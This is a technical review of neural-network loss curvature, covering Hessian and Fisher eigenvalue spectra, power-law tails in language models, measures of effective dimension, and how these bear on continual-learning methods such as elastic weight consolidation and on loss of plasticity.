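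The bulk of the Hessian's spectrum has a different origin from the outliers. In the 2018 paper, Papyan computed the Gauss-Newton matrix G and the residual term R separately for VGG11. The outliers appeared in G at about the same places as in the Hessian. R had no outliers but contributed most of the bulk. Sagun and colleagues had suggested that R might be negligible, but Papyan found that it never was and was sometimes larger than G. A Fisher or Gauss-Newton spectrum can therefore match the Hessian's outliers while its small eigenvalues differ from the Hessian's.

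Part of the spike at zero is due to the sample size. With 50,000 training images and ten classes, at most 450,000 of G's 28 million eigenvalues for VGG11 can be nonzero, which is less than 2%.

Ghorbani and colleagues followed the spectra of image networks through training and found that, after the first few steps, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero. The largest eigenvalues mostly stayed close to this bulk in networks with batch normalisation, but moved far from it in networks without. Batch normalisation is a common layer that rescales a network's activations using the statistics of the current batch of examples. In an image network of 460,000 parameters without this layer, the eigenvalues in a small interval around zero accounted for almost half of the total absolute curvature, measured as the sum of the absolute values of all eigenvalues.

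### Language models: a head and a power-law tail

Predicting the next token is a classification task with one class per token in the vocabulary, so by analogy a language model should have thousands of large eigenvalues. Meterez and colleagues trained a model with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. In the runs with 1 and 64 sequences per training step, its spectrum split near rank 8,192 into a head of large eigenvalues and a long tail of small ones. The head's eigenvectors lay mostly in the unembedding layer, the final matrix that turns the network's internal state into a score for each token. The tail's eigenvectors were spread over all the layers, roughly in proportion to each layer's parameter count.

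With 1,024 sequences per step, the split disappeared. The researchers attribute this to the Adam optimiser, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. They computed spectra with and without this rescaling, and argue that at large batch sizes it cancels the curvature of the unembedding layer. All their runs used the same vocabulary, so the claim that vocabulary size sets the size of the head rests on the position of the split and the location of the eigenvectors. Training models with vocabularies of different sizes would be a more direct test.

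In the tail, the eigenvalues followed a power law, λᵢ ∝ i^(−a), where i is the rank counted from the largest. The exponent a was about 0.96 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and 0.65 for the Hessian. Between rank 100,000 and rank 10 million, the eigenvalues therefore fell by a factor of about 80 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and about 20 for the Hessian. The exponents were the same at all three batch sizes, with and without Adam's rescaling, so these changes only multiplied the tail eigenvalues by a constant. The spectra also changed little between the middle and the end of training.

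Meterez and colleagues call this tail universal, which is a strong claim to make from one architecture at one size. They also report the match only up to rank 10 million, and about 94% of the model's 168 million eigenvalues lie beyond that.

*Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also reports power-law spectra in well-trained networks ranging from image classifiers to language models. It reports that the power-law structure of a language model's spectrum predicts how well the model generalises during training, while sharpness measures that often work for image networks are nearly useless for language models. Granziol and Juarev note that the models in that paper had fewer than a billion parameters.

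Papyan's measurement of the residual term R can be roughly compared with the exponent for the language model's Hessian. For VGG11 trained on handwritten digits, Papyan fitted a power law to the density of R's eigenvalues, meaning how many there are near each value λ, and found that it fell as |λ|^(−2.7). If a density falls as λ^(−β), the number of eigenvalues above λ falls as λ^(−(β−1)). That number is the eigenvalue's rank k, so eigenvalues fall with rank as k^(−a), where a = 1/(β − 1), or 0.59 here. A second method, which Papyan considers more precise, gave β = 2.2 and so a = 0.83. The language model's exponent of 0.65 lies between the two, but since two estimates for one matrix differ this much, the second digit of any published exponent is not very reliable.

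A straight line on a logarithmic plot is also weak evidence for a power law when the plot covers a limited range. In *Spectral Asymptotics of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, Calvo (2026) fitted several curves to the singular values of each layer's gradient. For most layers of image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a log-normal curve fitted better than a power law, although a power law described the largest few values well. Calvo did not run this comparison on Hessian eigenvalues, but the same problem could arise there.

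### Negative eigenvalues

The Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices have no negative eigenvalues, but the Hessian usually does. Ghorbani and colleagues found that large negative eigenvalues dominated the spectrum before training and disappeared within the first 1% of training steps. On CIFAR-10, the negative eigenvalues that remained at the end were much smaller than the positive ones. On ImageNet, a far larger dataset, the negative eigenvalues added up to 0.434 in absolute value and the positive ones to 0.449. They suspect that earlier results were misleading because they came from small datasets, which a network can fit perfectly, while even much larger networks do not fit ImageNet perfectly. This is consistent with R, which weights each example by its remaining error.

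In the language model that Meterez and colleagues studied, Adam's rescaling changed the negative eigenvalues most. After rescaling, they were as large in magnitude as the positive ones with 64 sequences per step and much larger with 1,024. Their eigenvectors lay almost entirely in the first weight matrix of each feed-forward block. The researchers suggest that some neurons there almost never activate. Adam's running estimate of the gradient's size would then shrink towards zero, and dividing by it would inflate the curvature. If so, these eigenvalues reflect Adam's rescaling more than the shape of the loss.

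Granziol and Juarev found extremely large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's open-weight model of 120 billion parameters. They read this as a sign that the model has not memorised the test text, since the loss can still fall steeply in some directions, and they speculate about a connection with hallucination. They call the plot only indicative, because they don't know what data OpenAI trained the model on and did not have the resources to repeat the run with larger samples. Their use of finite differences also casts doubt on the result, since Calvo discarded finite-difference results on smaller networks because half of the measured curvatures were spuriously negative.

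Negative curvature also makes an eigenvalue near zero harder to interpret. The curvature of the loss along a direction v is vᵀGv + vᵀRv. If the first term is 0.1 and the second is −0.1, the loss has no curvature along v, even though moving along v changes the network's outputs. A flat direction of the full Hessian may therefore leave only the average loss unchanged, whereas the outputs on the measured examples stay nearly the same along a flat direction of G.

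### What the decay rate implies

The exponent determines how much of the total curvature lies in the tail. If a model has 10⁸ parameters and its i-th largest eigenvalue is i^(−a), the flattest 90% of directions account for 12% of the sum of all eigenvalues when a = 1, and less than a millionth of it when a = 2. They account for 55% when a = 0.65, the exponent that Meterez and colleagues measured for the Hessian's tail.

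The sum matters because a random move spreads its length evenly over all the eigenvectors. At a minimum of the loss, a random move of length s raises the loss by ½s² times the average eigenvalue, to second order. When a is below 1, most of that increase comes from directions that each raise the loss only slightly. When a is 2, almost all of it comes from the first few eigenvectors.

These percentages illustrate the effect of decay but do not describe any particular model, because real spectra do not follow a single power law across all ranks.

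### Four ways to count directions

Researchers often reduce a spectrum to one number that is meant to count the directions with significant curvature. Four such numbers are common.

The ε-rank is the number of eigenvalues above a fixed threshold ε.

The effective dimension replaces the sharp threshold with a scale t and sums λᵢ/(λᵢ + t) over all the eigenvalues. An eigenvalue far above t contributes almost 1, one equal to t contributes ½, and one far below t contributes about λᵢ/t. The same terms arise when a network is trained on a quadratic loss plus a penalty of ½t times the squared distance it moves. If the loss alone is smallest at a distance x along eigenvector i, the loss plus the penalty is smallest at λᵢx/(λᵢ + t), so the network moves a fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + t) of the way.

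The stable rank is the sum of the squared eigenvalues divided by the square of the largest one. The name can cause confusion because the same formula, applied to the singular values of the matrix of per-example gradients, gives a different ratio, the sum of the unsquared eigenvalues of F divided by the largest. This is because the squared singular values of that matrix are the eigenvalues of F up to a constant.

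The participation ratio is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares.

If a spectrum has k equal eigenvalues and the rest are zero, the ε-rank, stable rank and participation ratio all equal k, and the effective dimension is close to k when t is small. These measures differ when the eigenvalues fall off gradually. For the model with 10⁸ parameters and λᵢ = i^(−a), their values are as follows.

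| | a = 0.65 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-rank, ε = 0.001 | 41,000 | 1,000 | 31 |
| Effective dimension, t = 0.01 | 175,000 | 1,380 | 15 |
| Effective dimension, t = 0.001 | 1,600,000 | 11,500 | 49 |
| Effective dimension, t = 0.0001 | 12,400,000 | 92,000 | 157 |
| Stable rank | 3.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Participation ratio | 830,000 | 219 | 2.5 |

At t = 0.001 and a = 1, each term in the effective dimension is 1/(1 + i/1000), and the sum is about 1,000 × ln(1 + 10⁸/1000), or about 11,500. With a = 2, each term is 1/(1 + i²/1000), and the sum is about √1000 × π/2, or about 50. The effective dimensions differ by a factor of more than 200, even though the two models have the same number of parameters and the same largest eigenvalue.

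For a = 1, the effective dimension is also more than eleven times the ε-rank at the same scale. The thousand eigenvalues above 0.001 contribute about 690 of the 11,500, and the many smaller ones contribute the rest, a small fraction each. If all the eigenvalues after the first thousand were zero, the ε-rank would stay the same and the stable rank would change by no more than a thousandth. The participation ratio, however, would fall from 219 to 34 and the effective dimension from 11,500 to 690. Whether researchers notice a change in the tail can therefore depend on which statistic they use.

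The stable rank and the participation ratio square the eigenvalues, so they mostly describe the largest ones. Calvo proves that if curvature decays as a power law with an exponent above 1, the participation ratio stays bounded however many directions there are. For an exponent of 2, the bound is 2.5. Calvo measured ratios between 1.0 and 1.8 per layer and concludes that learning is effectively one-dimensional in each layer, but measured curvature only along the singular directions of each layer's gradient. A layer with a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has at most 4,096 of these among nearly 17 million directions, so a low ratio does not describe the small eigenvalues of the full spectrum.

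All four statistics are meant for matrices without negative eigenvalues. In the effective dimension, the term for an eigenvalue of −t divides by zero. In the participation ratio, positive and negative eigenvalues cancel in the sum. For the ImageNet network that Ghorbani and colleagues measured, the signed sum is 0.449 − 0.434 = 0.015, and the sum of absolute values is 0.883. Using absolute values instead of signed ones makes the participation ratio about 3,500 times as large.

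### The choice of scale

The ε-rank and the effective dimension change when every eigenvalue shrinks by the same factor, but the stable rank and the participation ratio don't. With a = 1, dividing every eigenvalue by 10 cuts the ε-rank at 0.001 from 1,000 to 100, although no direction has become flatter relative to the others.

Ordinary training can produce such shifts. Ghorbani and colleagues saw the eigenvalues of an image network shrink towards zero when they lowered the learning rate, while Meterez and colleagues saw the curvature of their language model grow as the learning rate decayed. The Fisher eigenvalues also shrink as a network becomes more confident. If a network with two possible answers went from 50% to 99% sure of every example, and nothing else changed, the ε-rank in the example above would fall from 1,000 to about 40.

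*WinQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies quantisation-aware training, in which a model learns while its weights are rounded to a few bits. It counts a Hessian eigenvalue as zero if it lies between −0.001 and 0.001. In a language model of about a billion parameters with 3-bit weights, the share of zero eigenvalues rose from 7% at the start to 41% after 80,000 steps. At that point the share was 55% with 2-bit weights and 63% with 1-bit weights. The largest eigenvalue was also smaller with fewer bits, at about 6 with 3 bits, 2 with 2 bits and less than 1 with 1 bit. Small eigenvalues slow training at a given step size, as the paper argues, but the growing share of zeros could come from the whole spectrum shrinking, from a change in its shape, or from both. Comparing the threshold with the largest eigenvalue in each run would help to separate these.

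The choice of threshold would matter less if the spectrum had a gap. If ten eigenvalues were near 1 and all the others below 10⁻⁶, any threshold between these values would give an ε-rank of ten. Early plots of outliers and bulk looked roughly like this, which suggested a clean division between directions the network uses and directions that are free to change.

A power law has no such gap. Since λ₂ᵢ = 2^(−a)λᵢ at every rank i, every stretch of the tail has the same shape after rescaling, so the curve has no natural cutoff for counting eigenvalues. The language model's spectrum does split near the vocabulary size, but that split separates the unembedding layer's large eigenvalues from the rest, and the tail eigenvalues just past it are still far from zero.

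The scale therefore has to come from outside the spectrum. For retention, it can be set from the expected length of the move, s, and the largest tolerable increase in loss, δ. Moving a distance s from a minimum along a direction with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by ½λs², so the increase stays within δ if λ is at most 2δ/s². With δ = 0.0005, the limit on λ is 0.001 for a move of length 1 and 0.00025 for a move of length 2. In the example with a = 1, doubling the length of the move raises the number of directions that are too steep from 1,000 to 4,000.

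For learning, the scale depends on the length of training, because gradient descent with learning rate η needs about 1/(ηλ) steps to cover most of the distance along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. With η = 1, a thousand steps are enough for eigenvalues down to 0.001 and ten thousand for eigenvalues down to 0.0001, so training ten times as long raises the number of directions with large enough eigenvalues from 1,000 to 10,000.

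## The view that low-curvature directions are free to change

Many researchers take a small eigenvalue λ on old data to mean that the network can still change along the corresponding eigenvector, because moving a distance s in that direction raises the old loss by only about ½λs². Since most eigenvalues of a trained network are close to zero, they expect it to have plenty of room to learn new skills. Several methods for preventing forgetting rely on this expectation. However, most of the evidence for these methods concerns the few steep directions they protect rather than the many flat ones they leave free to change.

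### Parameters that the data determine

The idea is older than deep learning. In *Bayesian interpolation* (1992), David MacKay built on work by Gull and Skilling to count how many parameters a dataset determines. Suppose the prior, which describes the plausible parameter values before seeing any data, is Gaussian with variance 1/t in every direction. Let λ be the curvature of the loss, summed over the data, along one eigenvector of its Hessian. Near the best fit, the posterior, which takes the data into account, has variance 1/(λ + t) along that eigenvector. The data have therefore removed a fraction λ/(λ + t) of the prior variance. With t = 1, this is 99% for λ = 99 and about 1% for λ = 0.01. The sum of these fractions over all eigenvectors is the effective dimension, which in this setting counts the directions that the data determine.

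Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, applied this count to deep networks. They first proved that a linear model with k parameters and n < k observations has k − n directions in which the posterior variance equals the prior variance. Moving the parameters along these directions does not change any prediction on the training data.

They then tested the idea on a classifier with 2,181 parameters, small enough to compute every eigenvector of the Hessian. They trained it on 1,000 points in a spiral pattern, then moved its parameters a distance of about 10, half the length of the parameter vector, along a random combination of the 500 flattest eigenvectors. No point's label changed, but a move of only 0.1 along a combination of the three steepest eigenvectors substantially changed the boundary between the classes. The loss also looked constant in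 a plot of random combinations of the 2,000 flattest eigenvectors, though it rose for moves much longer than the parameter vector.

This is direct evidence about the tail, but it comes from a tiny network and from points like those it had trained on. Maddox and colleagues call the flat directions degenerate because moving along them barely changed the network's function, even on test points. These directions can therefore help it learn new skills only if the new inputs make it sensitive to them.

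The same work reports that effective dimension tracked the test loss of image networks of different widths. Maddox and colleagues computed it from 100 eigenvalues, so that result provides little evidence about the tail of the spectrum.

### Removing weights by their curvature

*Optimal Brain Damage* (LeCun, Denker and Solla, 1989) used second derivatives to make networks smaller. Deleting a weight θₖ means setting it to zero, which raises the loss by about ½Hₖₖθₖ² if the other weights stay fixed. The paper called this increase the weight's saliency and removed the weights with the lowest saliency, whereas the usual practice was to remove the smallest weights. By saliency, deleting a weight of 0.1 with curvature 100 raises the loss by 0.5, while deleting a weight of 1 with curvature 0.01 raises it by only 0.005. The method worked on a network that recognised handwritten digits.

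LeCun and colleagues assumed that the Hessian was diagonal. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, found that this assumption often led to removing the wrong weights. They used the whole matrix, both to choose which weights to remove and to adjust the remaining weights after each deletion. This let them remove more weights for the same error.

Pruning is a demanding test of flatness because setting a weight to zero changes it by its full magnitude. In the two-weight network at (1,1), lowering the first weight to 0 and raising the second to 2 is a move along the flat direction (1,−1). The Hessian predicts no increase in loss for this move, but the output falls from 1 to 0 and the loss rises to 0.5.

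### Sloppy models in physics and biology

The physicists Mark Transtrum, James Sethna and colleagues call a model sloppy when its behaviour depends on a few combinations of parameters, which they call stiff, and hardly at all on the rest. A model of a biological cell may have dozens of unknown reaction rates, and experiments may fix only a few combinations of them. According to *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015), the model's predictions can still be accurate if they depend on the same stiff combinations as the data.

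Sethna's group found this pattern in many models. *Sloppiness, robustness, and evolvability in systems biology* (2008) lists sixteen from systems biology, along with models of radioactive decay and quantum systems. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007) describes three biological models in which the largest Fisher eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the plausible region of parameters was over a thousand times as long as it was wide. The pattern does not arise in every model with several parameters, since fitting a plane to data points did not produce it.

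The comparison with neural networks has limits. In sloppy models, the eigenvalues are roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so each is roughly the same fraction of the one before. If that fraction is a third, the ten largest eigenvalues make up 99.998% of the total. Meterez and colleagues measured a language-model spectrum whose tail falls much more slowly, and its many small eigenvalues add up to a substantial share of the curvature.

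A sloppy direction is also not necessarily free to change. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) treats a model as sloppy if its smallest eigenvalue is less than about a thousandth of its largest. A model with eigenvalues from 100 to 10⁶ meets that condition, but the data may still determine every parameter well. *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* (2016) distinguishes sloppiness, which depends on the ratios between eigenvalues, from the inability to determine parameters, which depends on the eigenvalues' absolute size.

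### Deriving elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) turns MacKay's picture into a training method. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) derived it from Bayes' rule in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Suppose a network has learned task A from N_A examples, reaching the parameters θ_A, and must now learn task B from N_B examples.

1. If the two datasets are independent given the parameters, Bayes' rule gives log p(θ|A,B) = log p(B|θ) + log p(θ|A) − log p(B). The first term on the right is −N_B·L_B(θ), where L_B is the average loss on task B. The last term doesn't depend on θ. Everything the network needs to know about task A is therefore in the posterior p(θ|A).
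2. Expand log p(θ|A) to second order around its maximum, θ_A. The gradient is zero there, which leaves a constant minus ½(θ − θ_A)ᵀΛ(θ − θ_A). Here Λ is N_A times the Hessian on task A, plus the curvature of the prior. This amounts to replacing the posterior with a Gaussian, which is known as the Laplace approximation.
3. Replace the Hessian with the Fisher matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues and needs only first derivatives. Drop the prior's contribution.
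4. Keep only the diagonal entries Fᵢ, since the full matrix is too large to store.
5. Change the sign and divide by N_B.

The network then minimises

L_B(θ) + (c/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ_A,ᵢ)²

where the derivation gives c = N_A/N_B. In practice, researchers tune c. The penalty acts like a spring on each parameter, with a stiffness proportional to its Fisher value.

Suppose two parameters start at θ_A = (0,0) with Fisher values 9 and 0.01, and c = 1. Let the new loss be ½(θ₁ − 1)² + ½(θ₂ − 1)², so task B pulls both parameters equally towards 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves both to 0.1, because the penalty has no slope at the starting point. At the second step, the new task pulls each parameter with a force of 0.9. The penalty on θ₁ pulls back with 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, so θ₁ stops. The penalty on θ₂ pulls back with only 0.001, so θ₂ moves on to 0.1899. Training ends with each parameter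 at 1/(1 + Fᵢ), which is 0.1 for θ₁ and about 0.99 for θ₂.

| | Final parameters | Rise in old loss | Remaining new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (1, 1) | 4.505 | 0 |
| Equal stiffness of 4.505 on both | (0.18, 0.18) | 0.149 | 0.670 |
| EWC | (0.10, 0.99) | 0.050 | 0.405 |

EWC does better on both tasks than a penalty that spreads the same total stiffness equally, because θ₂ moves 99% of the way to its new target while raising the old task's loss by only 0.005. This advantage depends on the new task improving when θ₂ changes. If the new task needed only θ₁, the flat parameter could still change, but changing it would not help.

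### Tests of elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern on permuted MNIST, a series of handwritten-digit classification tasks that each shuffle the pixels in a different fixed order. With plain training, the network forgot the first task. An equal penalty on all weights preserved much of the first task but constrained the network too much to learn the second well, while EWC let it retain the first and learn the second.

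They also trained agents on ten Atari games in sequence. A score of 1 on a game meant human level, and scores were capped at 1, so the maximum total was 10. Agents with plain training never scored above 1 in total. Agents with EWC learned to play several games, though not as well as ten separate networks.

These results show that protecting parameters with high Fisher values reduces forgetting. To test whether the other parameters were free to change, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of an agent trained only on Breakout. As EWC assumes, noise scaled by the inverse Fisher values, and so larger where those values were small, did less damage than the same amount of noise spread evenly. But noise confined to parameters that the Fisher estimate treated as irrelevant, which should have done no damage, did as much as the inverse-Fisher noise. They saw this pattern whichever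 game they used, and concluded that the method was overconfident about which parameters were unimportant.

Scaling noise by inverse Fisher values puts most of it on the flattest parameters, so both tests disturbed much the same weights, and their agreement is less surprising than the damage. The damage is harder to square with the view that these weights are free to change. In the spiral classifier, far larger moves in flat directions had no effect on the labels. One difference is that Maddox and colleagues used exact eigenvectors, while the Atari test relied on a diagonal estimate. Another is that an agent with noisy weights may reach game positions that the estimate did not cover.

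### Better estimates of what is flat

A diagonal penalty can misrepresent flatness because it ignores interactions between weights. In the two-weight network at (1,1), it penalizes raising one weight and lowering the other as much as raising both, even though raising both changes the output far more.

K-FAC captures such interactions within a layer, and Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) used it in place of the diagonal in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*. EWC adds a new penalty around each old solution, which may count early tasks more than once because later solutions already account for them. Ritter and colleagues instead keep a single penalty around the latest solution and add each new task's curvature to it. *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning* (2021) calls the corresponding online version of EWC more mathematically sound.

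A network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained on 50 permuted-MNIST tasks in a row, kept an average accuracy above 90% with a K-FAC penalty. This almost matched a network trained on all the data at once and clearly beat the diagonal version. Ritter and colleagues scale the penalty strength so that its theoretical value is 1, and treat a large departure from 1 as a sign of a poor approximation. The best value for K-FAC was 3, and they found no value at which the diagonal version both stayed accurate on the first task and learned the latest one well.

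A second experiment trained one network on five image datasets in sequence.

| Dataset, in training order | Diagonal | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.5% | 97.2% |
| notMNIST | 93.4% | 94.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.1% | 90.4% |
| SVHN | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 53.8% | 59.1% |
| Average | 82.7% | 85.4% |

The gain from K-FAC grows from 0.7 points on the first dataset to 5.3 on the last, CIFAR-10. The network learned nothing after CIFAR-10, so forgetting can't explain the difference there. The K-FAC estimate seems to have left the network more room to learn, as one would expect if the diagonal one had been blocking harmless changes. This is indirect but useful evidence that a network can use its flat directions to learn.

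Each new task also adds stiffness, which leaves less room for the parameters to change. Ritter and colleagues expect enough flexibility to remain, since most directions of the Hessian are flat.

*Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) treats far more directions as free. It argues that a matrix with a single nonzero eigenvalue approximates the Fisher matrix in diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise, and it uses this matrix in the EWC penalty. This penalty restrains one direction for each old task and leaves every direction perpendicular to these unpenalised.

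A sensitive parameter can also look flat because of how researchers compute its Fisher value. Van de Ven's comparison includes a shortcut that squares a batch's average gradient instead of averaging the squared gradients of its examples. Popular continual-learning libraries use this shortcut, partly because PyTorch makes single-example gradients awkward to obtain. If two examples have gradients of +1 and −1, the average squared gradient is 1, but the squared average is 0. When the gradients in a batch of 128 are unrelated, averaging before squaring makes the estimate about 128 times too small, which would help explain why the shortcut needed a much larger penalty strength.

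On the split CIFAR-10 benchmark, the shortcut reached 83.4%, about the same as the empirical Fisher. The exact calculation on only 500 images reached 84.6% and took about as long as the shortcut, so van de Ven recommends using fewer examples rather than a cruder formula. Every version beat unprotected training by at least 13 points. EWC therefore seems to need only a rough ranking of parameters, so its success is only weak evidence that the smallest Fisher values are accurate.

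### Keeping updates out of steep directions

Instead of penalising changes, a method can forbid them in chosen directions. If u₁ to uᵣ are perpendicular unit vectors along the directions to protect, the method replaces each new gradient g with

g − Σᵢ uᵢ(uᵢᵀg)

and the update then has no component along any of them. Orthogonal gradient descent, which Farajtabar and colleagues proposed in 2019, builds the protected set from gradients of the network's predictions on earlier tasks. A related method by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato stores old examples and changes a gradient only if it would make performance on them worse.

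Projection is a strict test of the view, because the network must learn everything new through the directions that remain. In the two-weight network at (1,1), projection removes the whole gradient when the target changes from 1 to 2, so the network keeps its old output and learns nothing.

The theory behind these methods starts from a limit on forgetting. If θ_A is a minimum of the old loss and new training moves the parameters by Δ, then to second order

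rise in old loss ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ ½λ_max‖Δ‖²

because no direction has more curvature than the steepest eigenvector. If the method removes the r steepest eigenvectors from every update, λ_max becomes λᵣ₊₁. With eigenvalues λᵢ = 1/i, protecting a thousand directions lowers the bound for a move of a given length about a thousandfold. *Sculpting Subspaces* (2025) applies this argument to language models and chooses a separate number of protected directions for each layer. Its proof that this gives a tighter bound than a fixed number assumes that its measure of a layer's importance rises with the layer's curvature.

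*Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) gives the same kind of bound for a single step −η∇L_B, where η is the learning rate. The old loss rises by at most ½η²λ_max‖∇L_B‖². In the paper's bound for EWC, apart from correction terms, the sum of 1/Fᵢ over all parameters replaces λ_max. The flattest parameters, which EWC treats as free, make this sum large, so the guarantee is weakest for them. If only the penalty held a parameter back, a new-task gradient gᵢ would move it a distance gᵢ/Fᵢ, raising the old loss by ½gᵢ²/Fᵢ. In the worked example, θ₂ would move 100 units instead of 0.99 if the new-task gradient stayed constant.

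### Training for flatter minima

Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, used the λ_max bound to argue that ordinary training choices can reduce forgetting. They compared a "plastic" regime with a "stable" one that combines small batches, dropout, and a high initial learning rate that decays after each task. They expected these choices to lead to flatter minima and smaller parameter changes on later tasks.

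With two permuted MNIST tasks, forgetting of the first task was 19.4 when both tasks used the plastic regime and 1.6 when both used the stable one. Forgetting was 4.8 when only the first task used the stable regime and 12.5 when only the second did. The regime used for the first task therefore mattered more than the one used for the second, which fits the idea that flatness around the old solution protects it.

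The stable regime also beat EWC on sequences of 20 tasks. The table gives the average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training.

| | Permuted MNIST | Rotated MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 44.4% | 46.3% | 40.4% |
| EWC | 70.7% | 48.5% | 42.7% |
| Stable regime | 80.1% | 70.8% | 59.9% |
| All tasks at once | 86.5% | 87.3% | 64.8% |

EWC helped a lot on permuted MNIST but barely on the other two benchmarks. Mirzadeh and colleagues also found a high correlation between forgetting and the bound across networks trained with many different settings.

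The experiments cannot isolate the effect of curvature, because the stable regime both lowered the largest eigenvalues and reduced how far the parameters moved. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that other factors may have contributed. They also measured only the twenty largest eigenvalues, so their suggestion that dropout increases the number of small eigenvalues remains untested.

They point out that the bound is loose in high dimensions, since how much a random move raises the loss depends on the average eigenvalue. For 10⁸ eigenvalues λᵢ = 1/i, the average is about 0.0000002, so the bound is about five million times too high. This would be very good for retention if new training moved a network at random, but it does not, as we saw when the two-weight network's target changed.

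### Language models

The strongest recent result for the view comes from continued pretraining, in which a finished language model trains further on text from a new field. In *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the Fisher matrix to choose the training documents. They estimate the diagonal of the empirical Fisher on 50,000 general documents, using the actual next tokens. They then compute the gradient for each candidate medical document and rescale it in two ways. For the "anchor" copy, they multiply each entry by √Fᵢ to emphasise sensitive parameters, and for the "frontier" copy, they divide by √Fᵢ to emphasise flat ones. Finally, they pick a set of documents whose gradients are large and varied in both copies.

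TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, was trained on 4 billion tokens of medical text. Adaptation is the average gain in points on two medical question sets, and forgetting is the average drop in points on five general benchmarks.

| | Adaptation | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Random documents | +0.2 | 3.5 |
| EWC | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| Full method | +5.5 | 0.4 |
| Without the frontier term | +0.8 | 0.5 |
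| Without the anchor term | +4.2 | 5.0 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the full method gained 4.4 points and lost 0.1 to forgetting, while using random documents gained 0.5 and lost 2.5. Mixing general text back into training, the usual remedy for forgetting, did worse on both measures with 10 billion tokens than the full method did with 1 billion.

Removing the frontier term eliminated most of the adaptation and left forgetting almost unchanged. This is the best evidence from a language model that emphasising flat parameters helps with learning. It does not show that the flattest parameters are the most useful, because the method treats the flatter half of the parameters alike. Zhao and colleagues raise every Fisher value below the median to the median before dividing, to keep tiny values from dominating.

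Without the anchor term, documents chosen only for their effect on flat parameters caused more forgetting than random ones, which is harder to reconcile with the view. Training still used each document's full gradient, including its components along steep directions, so this does not prove that moves in flat directions caused the forgetting. But the anchor term favors documents with large gradients on sensitive parameters, and adding it reduced forgetting from 5.0 to 0.4. If every move in a steep direction harmed old skills, adding the term should have increased forgetting. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the documents it favors strengthen what the model already knows. The quadratic term ½ΔᵀFΔ cannot represent this strengthening, since it has the same value for a move and its reverse.

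They also report that after training on documents chosen without the Fisher matrix, Fisher values fell mainly for parameters where they had been high, and they interpret this as damage to old skills. Some fall is likely anyway, because the highest values in a noisy estimate tend to be lower when remeasured. That would not explain why the fall was smaller when they used the Fisher matrix to choose documents.

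Feng, Lin and Kao (2026), in *Learning in the Fisher Subspace*, apply the idea to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by freezing its weight matrices and training a small correction to each, the product of two thin matrices. They choose the correction's starting directions with a K-FAC estimate of curvature. On eight reasoning benchmarks, Llama2-7B averaged 83.1% when the correction started in the flattest candidate directions, 82.5% with random ones and 81.8% with the steepest. The order was the same for Llama3-8B and an image classifier.

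The gap between flat and random directions is only about twice the standard deviation between runs. Part of the gap may come from the size of the starting correction, which is smallest in the flattest directions because the method scales each direction by its curvature. With a different scaling, the ranking of directions held for both language models but disappeared for the image classifier. Choosing the starting directions also does not confine training to them, because gradient descent changes both thin matrices.

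Feng and colleagues measured curvature on the new task's data, and their main experiments tested accuracy on that task, so they give no evidence about retention. The results suggest that starting to learn in directions that are flat on the new data can work slightly better than starting in steep ones.

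## The view that lost curvature means lost ability to learn

A network trained on a series of tasks often gets worse at learning new ones. Some researchers attribute this to a loss of curvature. They find that most Hessian eigenvalues have shrunk towards zero by the start of a new task, and they argue that gradient descent can no longer make progress in the corresponding directions.

### Tests for loss of plasticity

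*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia et al., 2024) demonstrated this loss, as distinct from forgetting, in four settings that later work has adapted.

- Permuted MNIST runs for 800 tasks here, each with its own shuffling of the pixels, and the network sees each of the 60,000 images once per task. Accuracy rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily. Small networks suffered most, but even layers of 10,000 units lost some plasticity.
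- Continual ImageNet asks the network to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, and then moves on to another pair. Networks reached up to 88% on early tasks. After 2,000 tasks, they did little better than a linear network, or worse, at every learning rate.
- Incremental CIFAR starts with five classes of images and adds five at a time until there are 100. The tasks get harder, so the comparison is with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The continuing network was better at first, fell behind after 40 classes and ended 5% lower. It kept training on the old classes, so forgetting does not explain the gap.
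- Slippery Ant trains a simulated four-legged robot to walk while the friction of the floor changes every 2 million steps. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm did well until the first change and then did worse after each one.

Adding L2 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, often reduced the loss of plasticity. Continual backpropagation, which continually gives new random weights to a tiny fraction of the least-used units, worked better. Adam, dropout and normalisation made the problem worse.

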